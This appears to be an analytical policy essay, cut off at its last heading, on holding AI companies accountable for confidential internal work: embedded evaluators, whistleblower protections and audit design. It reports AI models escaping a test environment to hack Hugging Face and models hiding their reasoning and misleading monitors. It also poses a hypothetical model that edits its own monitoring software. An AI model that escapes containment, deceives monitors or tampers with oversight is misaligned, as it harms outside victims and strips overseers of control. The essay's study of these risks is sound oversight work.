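On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company's promise of "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of its findings.

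Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the new programme fell well short of that promise. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

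Publication terms vary by evaluator. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Transluce has a six-week engagement and, according to thezvi, cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

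This last restriction removes the information that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Each may still produce useful research, but even a thorough study of one training run would not necessarily reveal that another team had skipped a safety review.

| Assessment in 2026 | What evaluators could see | The company's control over publication | Could evaluators tell readers about redactions? |
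|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models, answers to questions, some internal records | Could redact its own information or leave silently | Yes, but METR marked only those it thought highly relevant |
| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI | Transcripts and other data, but not the main model | Could redact any non-public information | Yes |
| Monitoring test, OpenAI | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Broad summary only, with redactions | No |
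| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | Narrow redactions, no veto | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training records, pre-approved staff | Redactions, and control over the use of staff conversations | Yes |

### What evaluators can publish without giving away secrets

The companies are reasonably worried about trade secrets, because an embedded evaluator sees a great deal, some of it by accident, and will still know a useful training method after moving to another job. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. These measures protect against leaks but do not settle what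 should go into a public report.

Evaluators can publish many important findings without the underlying detail. They can report whether a company followed its own safety rules, when staff began using an unreleased model, whether anyone tested the safeguards first, and what share of the model's code a person checked. None of this would help a competitor build the model. Evaluators can also report that a monitoring system had a serious weakness, and whether the company has fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it. If an exact figure would reveal too much, they can often give a range instead.

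The objection is stronger when the confidential information is itself the evidence. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see in full. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, which published its judgement of the section in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. METR's October assessment of Anthropic had a similar limitation, because the company removed most of the key evidence. Readers of such reports learn the conclusion but can't spot a mistake in the reasoning. Apollo may have the same difficulty if it concludes that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, because explaining that conclusion fully might require describing the training.

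Sometimes even the existence of a project is secret. If a company were training a model to design a new kind of chip, one sentence about it could alert competitors. The evaluator could still report, without mentioning chips, that the company had an undisclosed project and had not done the safety review its rules required.

Trade secrets therefore justify removing technical details more often than conclusions. Companies may want a broader exemption. Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, would let developers redact "commercially sensitive" information but not findings that are only unfavourable. A finding that a company skipped a safety review is unfavourable, but it is also commercially sensitive if the company is about to sell shares. A better test is whether publication would help a competitor build something or only make people think less of the company. Somebody other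 than the company should apply that test, or the evaluator should at least be free to tell readers that it disagreed with the company about a redaction.

### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues tested whether evaluators could make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The auditors had three tasks:

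- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, data and computing power mattered more than access.
- To detect whether a developer had substituted a model's answer to a different question, access to the model's internal workings was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, some internal access was crucial, but more data and computing power helped only modestly. With kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

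A company that won't give evaluators access to its model's internals could sometimes offer them more queries and computing power instead. This substitute works least well when the evaluator suspects the company of tampering with the evidence, which is also when outsiders most need an evaluator.

The first two tasks used small, specially trained models, and the researchers had the correct answers for training their auditors, which a real auditor would not have. The experiments did not cover documents or interviews. An evaluator could send the invented project's model a million queries without learning who had allowed it to write training code.

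### Who pays

METR avoids some of the financial pressure that a commercial evaluator may feel. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update, and The Tribune reported that it was discussing embedded work at Anthropic using its own resources. But AI companies give METR free computing credits and access to their models, and it would struggle to assess their internal systems if they stopped inviting it in. It therefore has a reason to avoid offending them, even though they don't pay its salaries.

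Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, initially organised through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator could then annoy one company without losing all its income. The companies might still influence the fund together, so people outside the industry would need to decide who received the money. The fund also would not solve the problem of access unless companies had to admit the evaluators it chose.

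### Minimum conditions for independence

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues give more detailed recommendations. Together with the problems in the assessments described above, these suggest the following minimum conditions:

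1. Evaluators can see what the company's own staff would see if they were doing the same job. They can interview staff privately, and the company has to explain any refusal.
2. Evaluators choose their questions and can follow up unexpected findings. They can also keep their tests private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes the case that results are otherwise hard to trust, and a company that knew the tests could prepare for them.
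3. Payment does not depend on the findings, and evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the company. Illinois will impose similar limits on its auditors.
4. Evaluators have the final say over their conclusions and publish on an agreed schedule. The company has a limited time to correct errors and request narrow redactions.
5. Every report explains what the evaluators could not see and whether redactions affect the conclusions. If a company withdraws, the evaluators can say so.
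6. The company cannot punish evaluators for honest findings, and they can take serious or unresolved concerns to the board.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, because a company can change its models and safeguards within weeks. This would be expensive, and there are few qualified evaluators. A company that can't manage this yet could reasonably start with periodic visits and extra ones after serious incidents.

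METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions, while Faculty appears to fail the third because of its commercial ties. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement. The arrangement will face a harder test when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic strongly prefers to keep private.

Suppose an evaluator with METR's access visits the company where the chief of disruption works. One of the 40 employees mentions that an unreleased model is writing training code for its successor. The evaluator can ask to see the approval record, check how much of the code a person reviewed, and ask the chief of disruption who could have stopped the project. The evaluator could then publish the findings without printing any code, and could say that the description "explores new products" leaves out the most important part of the work.

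Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would have to involve OpenAI before pursuing a conversation with an employee who was not on the approved list. It could publish what it heard only with confirmation or independent evidence. Under the terms reported for Transluce, the evaluator could not publish any results about the model while the company used the model only internally.

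## What employees can reveal

An embedded evaluator may first hear about a confidential project from someone working on it. Employees are often the only people who can compare a company's statements with its work, because they can read both the website and the code. Directors and officials mostly see summaries that managers have approved.

Few employees can make the whole comparison, however, because need-to-know rules divide the evidence among them. In the invented project, an engineer might watch the model write training code but never see the summary of internal risks that the company sends to California. The lawyer who writes the summary may have heard from managers that experts check all the code, but cannot open the code to verify this. Neither would know if the summary were wrong unless they compared notes, which the access rules may forbid. The chief of disruption probably sees more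 of the project than anyone else, but may also have the most to lose by talking about it.

### Four ways to raise a concern

An employee who notices a problem can raise it inside the company, report it to a regulator, speak to the press or leak documents. Legal protection generally weakens in that order.

Raising a concern internally keeps the company's secrets confidential. The person who receives it may be able to fix the problem the same day, but may also have caused it. California protects some internal reports and some reports to officials, who can demand documents and question witnesses. But in most US states, the protection depends on the employee reporting a breach of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) name New York as the exception in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They point out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are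 not yet illegal.

A journalist can bring a concern to the public quickly and check it against other people's accounts. But an employee who describes confidential work to a journalist usually breaches a contract, and the company can usually dismiss them for it.

Leaked documents are the best evidence, since readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory, but they carry the greatest legal risk. A company can sue over a leaked trade secret, and prosecutors can bring charges if they think someone stole it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not a person who sends the same file to a reporter.

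Companies and their critics may disagree about whether an employee is a whistleblower or a leaker. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Meta about allegations that it had maligned whistleblowers as "leakers". According to EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), his office had received a letter alleging that Meta dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with a Senate committee.

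### The dispute at OpenAI in 2024

A non-disclosure agreement protects information, while a non-disparagement agreement protects the company's reputation by having the signer promise not to criticise it, even if the criticism relies only on public facts.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the relevant passages. Employees who refused to sign risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused anyway, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

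Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Vox then obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures show that Altman had an opportunity to find out about the provision, but they do not prove that he knew, because people sometimes sign papers without reading every clause.

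OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. But one former employee, responding to the LessWrong post *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, recalled that the release did not clearly allow any mention of the old agreement. This person asked OpenAI for permission to say that the agreement had existed, and the company granted it. Until then, an outsider could not have told whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed the agreement.

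On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

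Some current employees now speak more openly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. A non-disparagement agreement could have stopped a former employee from making such a statement, but an ordinary non-disclosure agreement would not, unless the statement revealed something confidential. Ending non-disparagement agreements therefore lets the public hear that employees are worried, but not necessarily the evidence that worries them.

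### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gave some of these employees legal protection in January 2026. The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", whom the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". What matters is therefore the employee's work, not how much they know.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against covered employees for making certain reports, or use a contract to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's other rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has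 the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office accepts incident reports from the public. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law is therefore safer going to the attorney general.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This should make it harder for one manager to keep bad news from the board.

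Suppose that 36 of the invented project's 40 employees build and run the model, and four monitor it for dangerous behaviour. Those four clearly qualify as covered employees. The chief of disruption may qualify too, if the job includes managing the model's risks. An engineer who writes software for the model probably doesn't, though one who checks the model's code for deliberate flaws could argue that this is "addressing" risk. No court seems to have decided how broadly to read the definition, so many of the 40 could not be sure they were covered before they spoke.

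California's general whistleblower law, printed in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), still covers the other employees. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use that law to report breaches of SB 53. The table shows the likely result if someone on the project reports to the attorney general with reasonable cause for their belief.

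| What the employee believes | Protection for the four who monitor the model | Protection for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The company falsely told the public that experts check all the model's code | Yes | Yes, as a suspected breach of SB 53 |
| The model could escape and cause a catastrophe, but the company has broken no law | Yes | Probably not |
| The model could seriously injure ten people, but the company has broken no law | Probably not | Probably not |
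| The phrase "explores new products" is too vague | No | No |

The third row follows from SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise. An engineer who notices a weakness in a test environment can rarely estimate how many people it might hurt.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, the employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This matters because the company often has another explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination and unrelated to the objections. The executive denies discriminating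 against anyone, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

The attorney general must publish anonymised totals of reports from covered employees every year from 2027, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These totals may be the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the new protection.

### Europe and the federal bill

The EU's general whistleblower directive requires confidential reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. Richter and Kusner (2026) explain in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that the AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of that Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, so an engineer would not have to show that their job included managing risk. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if officials have failed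 to act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and it is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. An employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that the Act applied should still be protected.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some protection to employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, but not if their only concern is a dangerous model.

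Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It has no threshold of 50 casualties and would also cover former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues say it would bar contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. The bill would probably protect that person, but it is unclear whether present law would have.

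In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5. If the present Congress does not pass it, it will lapse in January and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill has supporters in both parties, which may help it survive the change.

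### What anonymous sources can establish

Many employees still speak only anonymously. In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios, relying on more than two dozen unnamed people, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

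The number of sources makes it very likely that serious disagreement exists inside these companies, but it does not show how common each opinion is. Anthropic alone had around 3,000 employees in May, so two dozen people would be about 1% of its staff even if they all worked there. Worried employees are also probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The number also does not show how many people saw the behaviour themselves, since twenty of them may have read the same internal message about one test.

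The claims about the models are harder to assess. The report doesn't specify which models hid their reasoning, how often they did so or what the tests involved. A model that gave one misleading explanation in 10,000 attempts would be a different problem from one that did so regularly. Unnamed sources may have good reason to leave out details that could identify them, but outside researchers can't check the claims without that information.

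Public evidence supports parts of the account. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped from isolated environments. In August Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily, but said it improved on its predecessor by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said it routinely trained exploratory models it never intended to release, so the existence of a powerful unreleased model is not evidence that the company considers it too dangerous for the public. Both companies may have trained much stronger models between August and November.

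OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It cited its recent delay in training a model as an example. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company disputed that the models were hard to control or addressed the claim that some had hidden their reasoning. Companies often decline to discuss unreleased models, so this is not an admission. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report contained no response from executives to the allegation about profits.

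After the report appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A congressional committee could ask them what they had seen firsthand. Many employees would probably want legal protection before agreeing to testify.

### When a report identifies its author

Leaving a name off a report does little to protect its author if only a few people could have written it. Suppose the attorney general receives an unsigned report that the invented project's model edited its monitoring software one night, and that a reviewer wrongly dismissed the alert. The company then works out the report's contents from officials' questions.

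Forty people know about the project, so each has a 2.5% chance of having written the report. Only 12 can see the relevant code, so the chance rises to about 8% for each of them. Only three saw the alert, so each of them has a 33% chance. If one of the three had already complained to a manager, the company might think that person eight times as likely to have written the report as either of the others, which would raise the chance to 80%. The employee gave themselves away by raising the concern internally first, as most companies ask.

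An inspection can also reveal that somebody has made a report. If inspectors come only after a report, their arrival proves that there was one. Suppose instead that they visit after every report and at random in 20% of the other months, and that the company thinks there is a 10% chance of a report in any month. Over 100 months, there would be about ten visits after reports and 18 random ones, so only 36% of visits would follow a report. The chance that the employee who complained had reported the company would fall from 80% to about 29%, but the inspectors would have no tip to follow on the 18 random visits.

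### Audits that leave room for doubt

Richter and Kusner proposed a more careful version of this idea in July 2026. Their aim is plausible deniability, meaning that the company cannot tell much about whether a particular person made a report by watching which organisations the regulator audits. They require the following to hold for any method the company might use to detect a report:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

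The detection rate is how often the company concludes there was a report when there was one, and the false-alarm rate is how often it concludes this when there was none. The regulator chooses δ (delta), and a smaller δ gives more protection. If δ is 0.1 and the company initially thinks a report is as likely as not, watching the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%.

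An older method is to audit the organisation with the most reports some of the time and a random one the rest of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that this gives strong protection only if nearly all the choices are random. With two companies and a δ of 0.1, the regulator would choose the company with fewer reports at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, no matter how many reports the other company had attracted.

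Their own method adds random noise to each company's count of reports and audits the company with the highest noisy count. The count starts again after an audit. A large difference between the companies can outweigh the noise, so the regulator makes fewer mistakes as reports accumulate. For the first choice between two companies, their formula reduces to:

chance of choosing the wrong company = Φ(−lead ÷ s)

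The lead is how many more reports one company has than the other, and s is the typical size of the noise in that difference. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the regulator makes one audit a month for a year and sets δ at 0.1, s is about 7.7 reports. The chance of choosing the wrong company is then 45% with a lead of one report, 26% with a lead of five, and 10% with a lead of ten.

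A lead of ten reports would be hard to reach in a small project, because a quarter of the 40 employees would have to come forward, even if each reported once and nobody reported the other company. One or two reports would barely affect the regulator's choice. The method seems better suited to large organisations that generate many reports. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee. Someone who reported three times could give the company an advantage of up to 15 percentage points instead of five.

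In simulations the method did much better than the older one, but Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits. They assume that the regulator keeps the reports secret, and warn that an audit with a very narrow scope can still expose someone. For example, if inspectors arrive and immediately ask about the alert that three people saw, random selection gives those people little protection.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, so California would need new audit powers to try this. Illinois may unintentionally provide some of the same protection. Large developers there must have an audit every year whether or not anyone complains, so an audit will not suggest that someone has complained. An employee could raise a concern with the auditor during the audit, as long as the auditor asked the company about enough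 other subjects to hide the source of the concern.

### The company's side

Companies have good reasons for asking employees to keep secrets. Most confidential information has nothing to do with wrongdoing, and publishing it may help rivals or thieves without telling the public anything it needs to know. Someone who takes files to a competitor might also claim afterwards to have been exposing a danger. The "right to warn" signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Under SB 53, officials who pass an employee's report to other government bodies must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, and the public cannot obtain the report under the state's records law.

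Employees can also be wrong, and need-to-know rules make mistakes more likely. An engineer who sees a model switch off its monitor may not know that safety staff set up the situation as a test. A report could then stop useful work for weeks and put an innocent reviewer under suspicion. Few people would report anything if they had to be certain first, so the law protects an employee who had reasonable cause for a mistaken belief, though it does little for a reviewer who is wrongly suspected.

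A company can therefore reasonably ask employees to raise most concerns internally first, where someone with wider access can correct a misunderstanding. This is fair only if the people who receive the concerns are independent of the project and can protect whoever raised them. In the invented project, someone outside the chief of disruption's chain of command could receive the report about the alert and review a month of alerts from several teams. Dozens of people would then answer questions, including the three who saw that alert, so it would be harder to identify who reported it.

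## Does undisclosed work escape accountability?

Officials, evaluators and employees can each bring out some information about a company's confidential work, but none of them sees all of it. A critic could argue from this that much of the work escapes accountability:

1. People can hold a company to account only if they, or someone acting for them, can learn what it does.
2. Confidential AI work can affect outsiders before the company releases anything.
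3. For much of this work, nobody outside the company gets information that they can check.

Much of this work therefore escapes accountability.

The argument can only be about forums outside the company, because the chief of disruption may answer fully to the board. "Learn" must also mean more than hearing the company's own version. A regulator who receives a one-page summary has learned something and can ask about it, but cannot tell whether the answers are true. The conclusion follows from the other two premises without the one about harm, which explains why the conclusion matters. Few people would mind if a secret phone design went unexamined.

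### Knowing on the public's behalf

An AI company may still be accountable for a project it keeps from the public, because a regulator can know everything about it. Drug companies, as Kwon and Casper point out, must send detailed trial plans and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Most patients never read the trial data for their medicines and rely on the agency to do so.

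A regulator can hold companies accountable for undisclosed work only if it sees the evidence, can act on it, and answers to the public. In California, the public cannot see the quarterly summaries of internal risk, so voters have little way of telling whether officials read them closely or file them unread.

It also matters whom the official acts for. California's officials act for Californians, and when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, nobody in the state's reporting system was acting for Australia. An evaluator such as METR at Anthropic is also in an awkward position, because the company chose it and can dismiss it.

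Another objection is that courts hold companies to account for work that nobody outside the company had heard of. If a factory leaks a chemical, its neighbours can sue even though they never knew the factory used it. Accountability still depends on somebody learning the facts, but they may learn them after the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to be careful with secret projects. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic's chief executive that new AI laws should not weaken this kind of liability, but doubts that it is enough on its own.

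Liability works worst for a model that builds other models. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, raises the concern that liability might slow down public releases and leave internal use untouched, because internal use does not cause direct harm. If the invented project's model wrote a flaw into its successor, and two years later the flaw cost one of the successor's customers a lot of money, the customer would need the records of a project they had never heard of to trace the loss.

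### Harm before release

For cars and toys, the main risk is to the person who buys them, so it makes sense to test them before sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that AI companies' safety policies had mostly copied this approach, and argues that it does not suit AI. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways a model could do damage while only staff can use it. Someone might steal it, or the model might misuse its access to the systems that train models or tamper with its successor's training data. Kwon and Casper add that public products come out of internal work, so a company's private choices affect people who only use the finished model.

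The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case so far. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment. The models got out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them into Hugging Face's servers. California's complaint, as summarised by IBTimes UK, says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21.

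California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued in November, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and rejects the idea that the agents simply ran amok. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping before they reached Hugging Face, while assuring the public that its testing had strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta also says that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, CBS News reports. If so, it will be harder for the company to argue that nobody could have expected one. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, and no court has ruled.

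The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. The state has also listed 100 unnamed "Does", which lets it add people or companies later. For now, California is holding the organisation responsible as a whole, which requires the least knowledge of what happened inside it. To hold individuals responsible, the state would have to find out who approved the test, who saw the early signs and who had the power to stop it. Bonta's complaint makes an argument much like the critic's, claiming that the extent of OpenAI's violations is "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

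The case supports the premise about harm but counts against the claim that confidential work always escapes accountability. OpenAI has had to explain itself to outside investigators and a state government, and may face penalties, but only after the damage was done. Hugging Face could hardly have asked about the safety of a test it did not know about. The victim was also a technology company with its own engineers, and OpenAI chose to announce what had happened. If a model quietly damaged its own successor, there might be no victim to complain.

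*What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) argues that people have read too much into incidents like this one. It compares their reaction to testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. This is a fair point about how dangerous the same models would be in ordinary use. It helps less with whether confidential work can hurt outsiders, because crash tests are designed not to hurt people.

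A better objection is that most confidential projects are nothing like this, but involve new phones, cameras, chips, office software and company purchases. Nobody can say what share of confidential projects could do serious harm, but it is probably small. The premise is only that such work *can* affect outsiders, which is still true. But a critic who wants every confidential project disclosed would have to explain what the public gains from hearing about a camera a year early. The argument should be limited to work that could seriously harm people outside the company, which includes work on a model that writes training code for its successor.

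### Whether anyone outside can check

At the end of 2026, some outsiders can now check what Anthropic and OpenAI do in private. METR's team at Anthropic sees roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. According to thezvi, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. One claim they are testing is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Previously, outsiders could not have expected an independent check of that claim.

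The legal channels reach more companies, but they give officials less to check. States get only summaries, and the audits in Illinois have not begun. Companies may also treat a legal report as a formality. In the essay on pacing, thezvi says it would be hard to specify a risk report that a determined developer could not game. He also points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions.

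Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because officials can later use the safety frameworks that California makes them publish against them. That risk should deter outright lies, which a prosecutor can quote in court. It will do less to deter vague statements, and most gaps between what companies say and do come from vagueness or silence.

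Anthropic's latest delay shows that the threat of a legal penalty can partly replace outside checks. On November 30 the company said it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that no outsider could verify the delay, because nobody outside had seen the original date or would see the new one. But it also noted that Anthropic had told investors in October, in its share prospectus, about a delay of more than a month. Companies can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so the writer accepted that something had moved. An evaluator with METR's access could probably settle this by looking at the schedule.

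The best scrutiny is voluntary and covers only a few companies. xAI did not join METR's review of internal agents, and a developer that declines every voluntary review can still comply with the law by providing summaries. It is therefore reasonable to guess that much undisclosed work escapes accountability, but no one can measure how much.

The critic is right about a narrower group of confidential projects, those that could seriously harm outsiders, that the company has not let anyone independent examine, and that have not yet visibly gone wrong. Outsiders have no dependable way to hold the company to account for these projects. The invented project would be one of them at a company with no embedded evaluators. A useful remedy has to inform outsiders about such projects without ignoring the companies' reasons for secrecy, which are competition, theft, misuse and embarrassment.

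### A standard set of disclosures

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies answer a standard set of questions about the models they use internally. The questions fall into four categories: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs them. They cover what an outsider would need to know about the invented project, as well as what share of the company's internal computing goes to these models, how the models score on tests of misbehaviour and which uses the company forbids, such as having a model alter its own weights.

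Answering everything would take work and involve some real risk, so they pick out four questions as priorities:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models in areas that matter, such as hacking?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

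They chose these partly because companies already disclose similar things. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic promises in its policy that its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose greater risks than its public ones.

Each company would write a short report for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted evaluators. It would update them whenever its internal use changed significantly or after 90 days, whichever came first, though the report could be brief if little had changed. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to adding a section to the document that accompanies each new public model, because much internal work is not tied to any release. They admit that "significant change" needs a definition. One definition they discuss is a change that invalidates the company's published safety case.

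The scheme handles concerns about competition fairly well. A company can delay telling the public how an internal model is related to its other models, and can publish rough figures instead of exact ones. Anthropic has already said that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average, without revealing how it trained the model. On theft and misuse, Charnock and colleagues consider it mostly safe to describe the methods that shape a model's behaviour. Details of the detectors that catch violations would go only into the private report, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could learn to avoid the detectors.

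A private report can still embarrass a company even if regulators keep it confidential. Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators may dislike what they read. No remedy should protect a company from that embarrassment, since it is a large part of accountability. Charnock and colleagues also raise a more worrying possibility, that a company will point to a rival with weaker controls and say its own are good enough.

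The scheme's main weakness, as its proponents acknowledge, is that outsiders cannot verify a company's report without access to its models and the systems around them. A company could understate what its model can do, and the regulator might never know. The scheme therefore also needs evaluators or auditors. It covers only internal use of AI models, so it would not have revealed Project Maven's military customer to Google's employees.

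Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running and for how long, but made this a lower priority. That seems a mistake if the aim is accountability, because without a list of deployments a regulator may not notice that a report is missing. The list would take little extra work, since Charnock and colleagues expect companies to inventory their internal models anyway when they start reporting.

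### Ninety days in public first

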